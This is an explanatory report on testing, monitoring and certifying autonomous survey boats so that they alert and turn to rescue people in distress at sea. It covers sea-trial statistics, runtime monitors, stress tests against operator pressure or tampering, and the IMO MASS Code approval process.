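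Software that learns from rewards needs different tools because its behaviour is partly random. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) places duties on such an agent and analyses them with probabilistic model checking. The method does not yet handle conflicts between norms, such as a duty to reach one swimmer and a duty not to run over another. This is a good reason to keep the rescue decision out of any learned component for now.

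### Simulation

Simulation makes it practical to run thousands of encounters, but the designer has to decide which parts of the test are real. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) tested software that enforces "if, then, unless" rules on an assistive robot for patients. The software chose the correct obligation in all 750 test cases, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds.

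The result is good evidence that the software applies its rules correctly and quickly. The tests did not cover perception, because the test program supplied the conditions directly. The expected answers also came from the rules, so the 750 cases could not show whether the rules themselves were good. To assess the rules, De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four experts, who suggested several changes and one extra rule.

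Random test cases can miss rare failures, so some testers search for failures directly. Most of this maritime work concerns collisions. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) calls verifying that software applies the collision regulations reliably "a major safety challenge". In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) wrote three of those rules in temporal logic so that a computer could search for situations where a vessel breaks them. In this formal version, a vessel that has to give way must manoeuvre within a set time, and the risk of collision must be over within twice that time.

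The rescue rule also sets a deadline after a trigger, so the same method should work. The computer scores each simulated encounter by its margin. If the alert is due within 60 seconds and the boat sends it after 40, the margin is 20 seconds. The computer then changes the weather, the number of detections or the state of the link, keeps the changes that shrink the margin, and repeats until the margin falls below zero or the search time runs out. Any failure it finds is a real failure in the simulation, but a search that finds none can't be used to estimate the failure rate, because the cases are not a representative sample of voyages.

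### Trials at sea

Only sea trials test the cameras, the hull and the links together. Dummies should stand in for swimmers, since a propeller fault could kill a volunteer. A useful dummy is warm enough for a thermal camera to detect, floats with only its head showing and carries a tracker, so that the tester knows where it was if the boat missed it. For dinghy trials, the tester can load a real dinghy with weighted dummies. Dummies will not rush to one side as people might, so some trials should shift the load suddenly.

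The watchkeeper should not know when a trial will start. Some trials should contain only buoys and driftwood, because otherwise the boat could score well by raising an alarm at everything. Before the trials, the tester and the rescue coordination centre should agree where test alerts will go, so that the alerts do not divert real ships.

The number of trials depends on the failure rate someone wants to rule out. If each trial has the same independent chance *p* of a miss, the chance of no misses in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that a clean record leaves plausible, with 95% confidence:

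*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

| Miss rate to rule out | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | About 300 | About 470 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,740 |

At 12 trials a day, 300 trials take 25 days and 3,000 take 250 days. Few companies will spend a year testing with dummies at sea, so a claimed miss rate of 0.1% is probably based on simulation.

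These figures suit tests of alerts and decisions, which a boat can realistically complete without a failure. For detection, testers need to estimate the miss rate, since even a good detector misses some people. If the boat misses 15 dummies in 300 trials, its observed miss rate is 5%, and the true rate is probably between about 3% and 8%.

The weakest assumption here is that the trials are independent. Thirty trials on one calm afternoon share the same light, waves and dummy, so they provide less information than thirty trials on different days. If a team runs 30 trials on each of ten days, and outcomes on the same day have a correlation of 0.2, the 300 trials provide only as much information as about 44 independent ones. If there are no misses, the team can then rule out miss rates above about 7%, whereas 300 independent trials would rule out rates above 1%. The overall figure can also hide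 poor performance in particular conditions. If only 30 of the 300 trials took place at night, a night-time miss rate of up to 9.5% remains plausible after a test with no misses, even if every trial was independent.

### Why calm water is not enough

In a pool in Norway, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on Spec*, ran a one-metre model tug towards a larger model ship. They compared three monitors that tell the tug when the collision rules require it to turn. One used the time until the vessels would be closest. Another predicted a single path for the other ship. Their own calculated the whole range of positions the ship might reach. These are the results for head-on encounters:

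| Monitor | Collisions in still water | Collisions in waves |
|---|---|---|
| Time to closest approach | 0 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Single predicted path | 0 of 6 | 3 of 8 |
| Range of positions | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

In still water, no collisions occurred with any of the three monitors, even though the single-path monitor failed to recognise three of its six encounters. A tester who counted only collisions would have passed it. Rescue trials should therefore record whether the boat recognised the dummy, as well as whether it ended up nearby.

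The samples are too small to measure the effect of waves, and chance could explain the difference between none in six and three in eight. The new monitor had no collisions in eight head-on encounters, but that is still consistent with a collision rate of up to 31%. The experiment is still a good warning, because the waves were only 2.5 to 3.5 cm high and a motion-capture system gave the tug the exact positions of both vessels. Scaled up to a 7-metre boat, the waves would be about 18 to 25 cm high, which most sailors would call calm.

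Rougher water makes every part of a rescue harder at the same time. Waves hide people's heads, the camera rolls with the hull, and the boat is harder to control as it drifts down on a swimmer. Trials should therefore cover the whole operational envelope, meaning all the conditions in which the flag State has approved the boat to work. If the roughest trial took place in half-metre waves, the boat should be approved for rescue only in waves up to that height, and the company should explain what the boat will do for people it finds in 1.5-metre waves.

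### Monitors that run on board

A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks the rule during real voyages. For the one-minute alert, it starts a clock when the duty to act begins. It marks the duty as pending until the boat sends the alert, and as broken if 60 seconds pass first. It can then call the master, or send the alert itself.

For some rules, a monitor must give a warning before the vessel breaks them. Dietrich and colleagues built such a monitor using about 100 runs of a physical model vessel in a pool, which showed how far waves and other disturbances pushed it. They then used simulations to produce the range of likely movements. The monitor scores compliance with the rule across that range and acts on the most dangerous plausible case. It ran about 1.4 times a second, which is fast enough for slow vessels. Its guarantee assumes that conditions at sea match those in the data.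 Even in the same pool, the disturbances fell outside the expected range in 2 of 60 trials with waves.

A monitor that relies on the decision layer's own estimate of whether someone is in distress will miss the same cases the decision layer misses. If the detector fails to pick up a dinghy, the monitor never starts timing the vessel's response. A second camera with different software would catch some of these cases, and a person ashore could look for others in random stretches of video. The monitor can also check for things that need no judgement, such as whether someone has switched off a camera or raised an alarm threshold.

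### A test against a contrary mission

In the tests described so far, everyone involved wants the boat to pass. The most important test of the duty to rescue puts the boat and its crew ashore under pressure to put the mission before the rescue. The tester runs an encounter without that pressure, repeats it with an order, setting or fault that favours the mission, and compares both runs with the written rule.

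| Pressure | What the tester does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| An order | A manager tells the master to continue; in some runs the master does not answer at all | The alert goes out within one minute and the boat turns within five, unless the master logs a permitted exception |
| Altered settings | Load a mission file that deletes the rescue branch, hides detections or marks the survey block as a safety limit | The boat rejects the first two files; someone outside the project team reviews every change to a safety limit |
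| A cut link | Disconnect the satellite before the watchkeeper answers, after the trigger, and during the approach | The boat repeats the alert by VHF and stays with the people |
| A full schedule | Queue survey lines without a gap, and fill the data link with survey results | The boat alerts and turns as quickly as it does with an empty schedule |

The tester should also combine pressures, since it is common for a company to be busy while a link is failing. Four pressures, each on or off, make 16 combinations. Testing each combination in 20 different encounters would take 320 simulated runs, and the tester could repeat the most worrying ones at sea.

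Some test encounters should include a good reason to stay away, such as a minefield between the boat and the dinghy. Otherwise a boat that approached every dinghy would get a perfect score. The master's override must also work, because a boat that did not follow a master's sound decision would break the rule too.

The tester needs the same access as the company's own staff, because those staff might alter the settings. Rules that are easy to change need special attention. The system that De Sanctis and colleagues built accepts new rules while the robot is running, and when several "unless" clauses apply, the last one takes precedence. That flexibility suits a rehabilitation centre, but the owner of a survey boat could add "unless the survey is late" as the last clause, and the software would correctly enforce it every time.

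One unexplained breach should fail the boat. The trial-size table does not apply, because a setting that suppresses an alert once will do so whenever someone uses it. The tester should take a digital fingerprint of the software and compare it with the fingerprint of the version the boat carries on its next voyage.

### The MASS Code's approval process

The MASS Code is the obvious place for such a test, though the survey boat falls under it only if the flag State extends the Code to small craft. For a crewless cargo ship, IMO sets out five steps, which may overlap:

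1. **Preliminary design.** The company submits a concept of operations, which describes what the ship will do, in which modes and within what limits, along with a first risk assessment.
2. **Preliminary approval.** It adds a full risk assessment, a summary of which tasks fall to people and which to software, a list of departures from existing rules, and a verification and validation plan. Verification checks the ship against its technical requirements, and validation checks that it works in real conditions, including bad ones.
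3. **Testing.** The company carries out the plan. It may use simulation, but not as a substitute for full-scale trials.
4. **Final approval.** It shows that the results meet the agreed requirements, and a surveyor inspects the ship before the flag State or an organisation it recognises issues the certificate.
5. **Operation.** Surveyors return every year, and after major changes.

Rescue can be left out at several points. One is the risk assessment, which covers risks to people on board, the environment and the ship itself, but not to people in the water, although elsewhere the Code counts "persons in distress" among the third parties a ship may deal with. A company could complete the assessment in good faith without considering what happens to a dinghy the ship passes.

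The verification and validation plan should consider eight matters:

- high-risk functions from the risk assessment
- limits and safety requirements
- cybersecurity
- incorrect or unexpected inputs
- reactions to faults
- fail-safe modes and fallback states
- procedures for the tests
- hazards that the tests might create

The Code does not specifically require a test of how a vessel handles a conflict between its mission and a rescue. A flag State could treat an order to continue the mission as an unexpected input, or insist that the risk assessment rate abandoning people in distress as a high risk. It can also ask for the test directly, because the Code lets it request information beyond the listed documents.

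The certificate has a box for chapter 21, on search and rescue. The flag State may agree to waive this chapter, like others on specific functions, depending on the concept of operations and the ship's functions. The waiver does not remove the master's duty under SOLAS. A blank box could mean either that the flag State waived the chapter or that it found the existing rules sufficient, and the form has no space for a reason. The separate certificate for the remote operations centre has the same box and also no space for a reason. A flag State could attach a page to both certificates with its reasons and the results of the rescue trials.

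A provisional certificate lets a ship operate before testing ends, for a set period in a set area, once its individual systems have passed their tests and the flag State has accepted any simulations. The ship may meet people in distress on its first day at sea, so the flag State should require the alert and the contrary-mission test before it issues the certificate.

After approval, a new survey should follow any update that may affect a piece of software's stability or security, or any change to the concept of operations. Changing an alarm threshold might not count as either. If the company has to list the threshold and other rescue settings in the concept of operations, changing any of them also changes that document, so a surveyor has to look at it.

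### Records ashore

The Code provides for logs detailed enough to reconstruct what the ship did, including decisions its software made. The remote operations centre should keep its data in tamper-proof storage, and the flag State and marine investigators should get the logs on request.

A ship's log can reveal tampering if each entry has a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. Changing an old entry then changes every later code. If the ship sends the latest code to the flag State each day, the company cannot rewrite last week's log unnoticed. The method does not help with things the ship never recorded, such as the view from a camera that was off.

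The minimum storage period is only 30 days, though inquiries and court cases can start months or years later. The Code also gives survivors and their lawyers no right to the logs.

### Who could check

| Checker | What it can see | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Class society, a body that surveys ships, often on behalf of flag States | Design documents, test results, the ship and its records at surveys | Settings changed between surveys; pressure on staff |
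| Flag State | The whole approval file, and logs on request | Technical faults, if it lacks specialists; encounters nobody reported |
| Accident investigator | Logs, messages and witnesses after a casualty | Cases in which nobody knew the ship was there |
| Outside tester | How the boat and its watchkeepers behave under pressure | Causes inside the software, unless the company gives access |

Class societies, flag States, investigators and outside testers also have different incentives. An owner usually pays the class society and can choose another one, and a flag State may not want to lose the registration. Investigators are more independent but start work only after harm has occurred. The NTSB investigated the craft on Lake Erie because a motorboat had run over it, and only then established that its cameras had been off. An outside tester can look for such problems earlier but needs the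 right to publish failures, because otherwise the company can keep them secret.

All of these checkers could overlook a boat that passes a dinghy in the dark and records nothing. A flag State could test for this failure with unannounced trials. It would tell the rescue coordination centre, leave a dinghy full of warm dummies on the boat's route during a paid survey, and wait to see whether an alert arrives.
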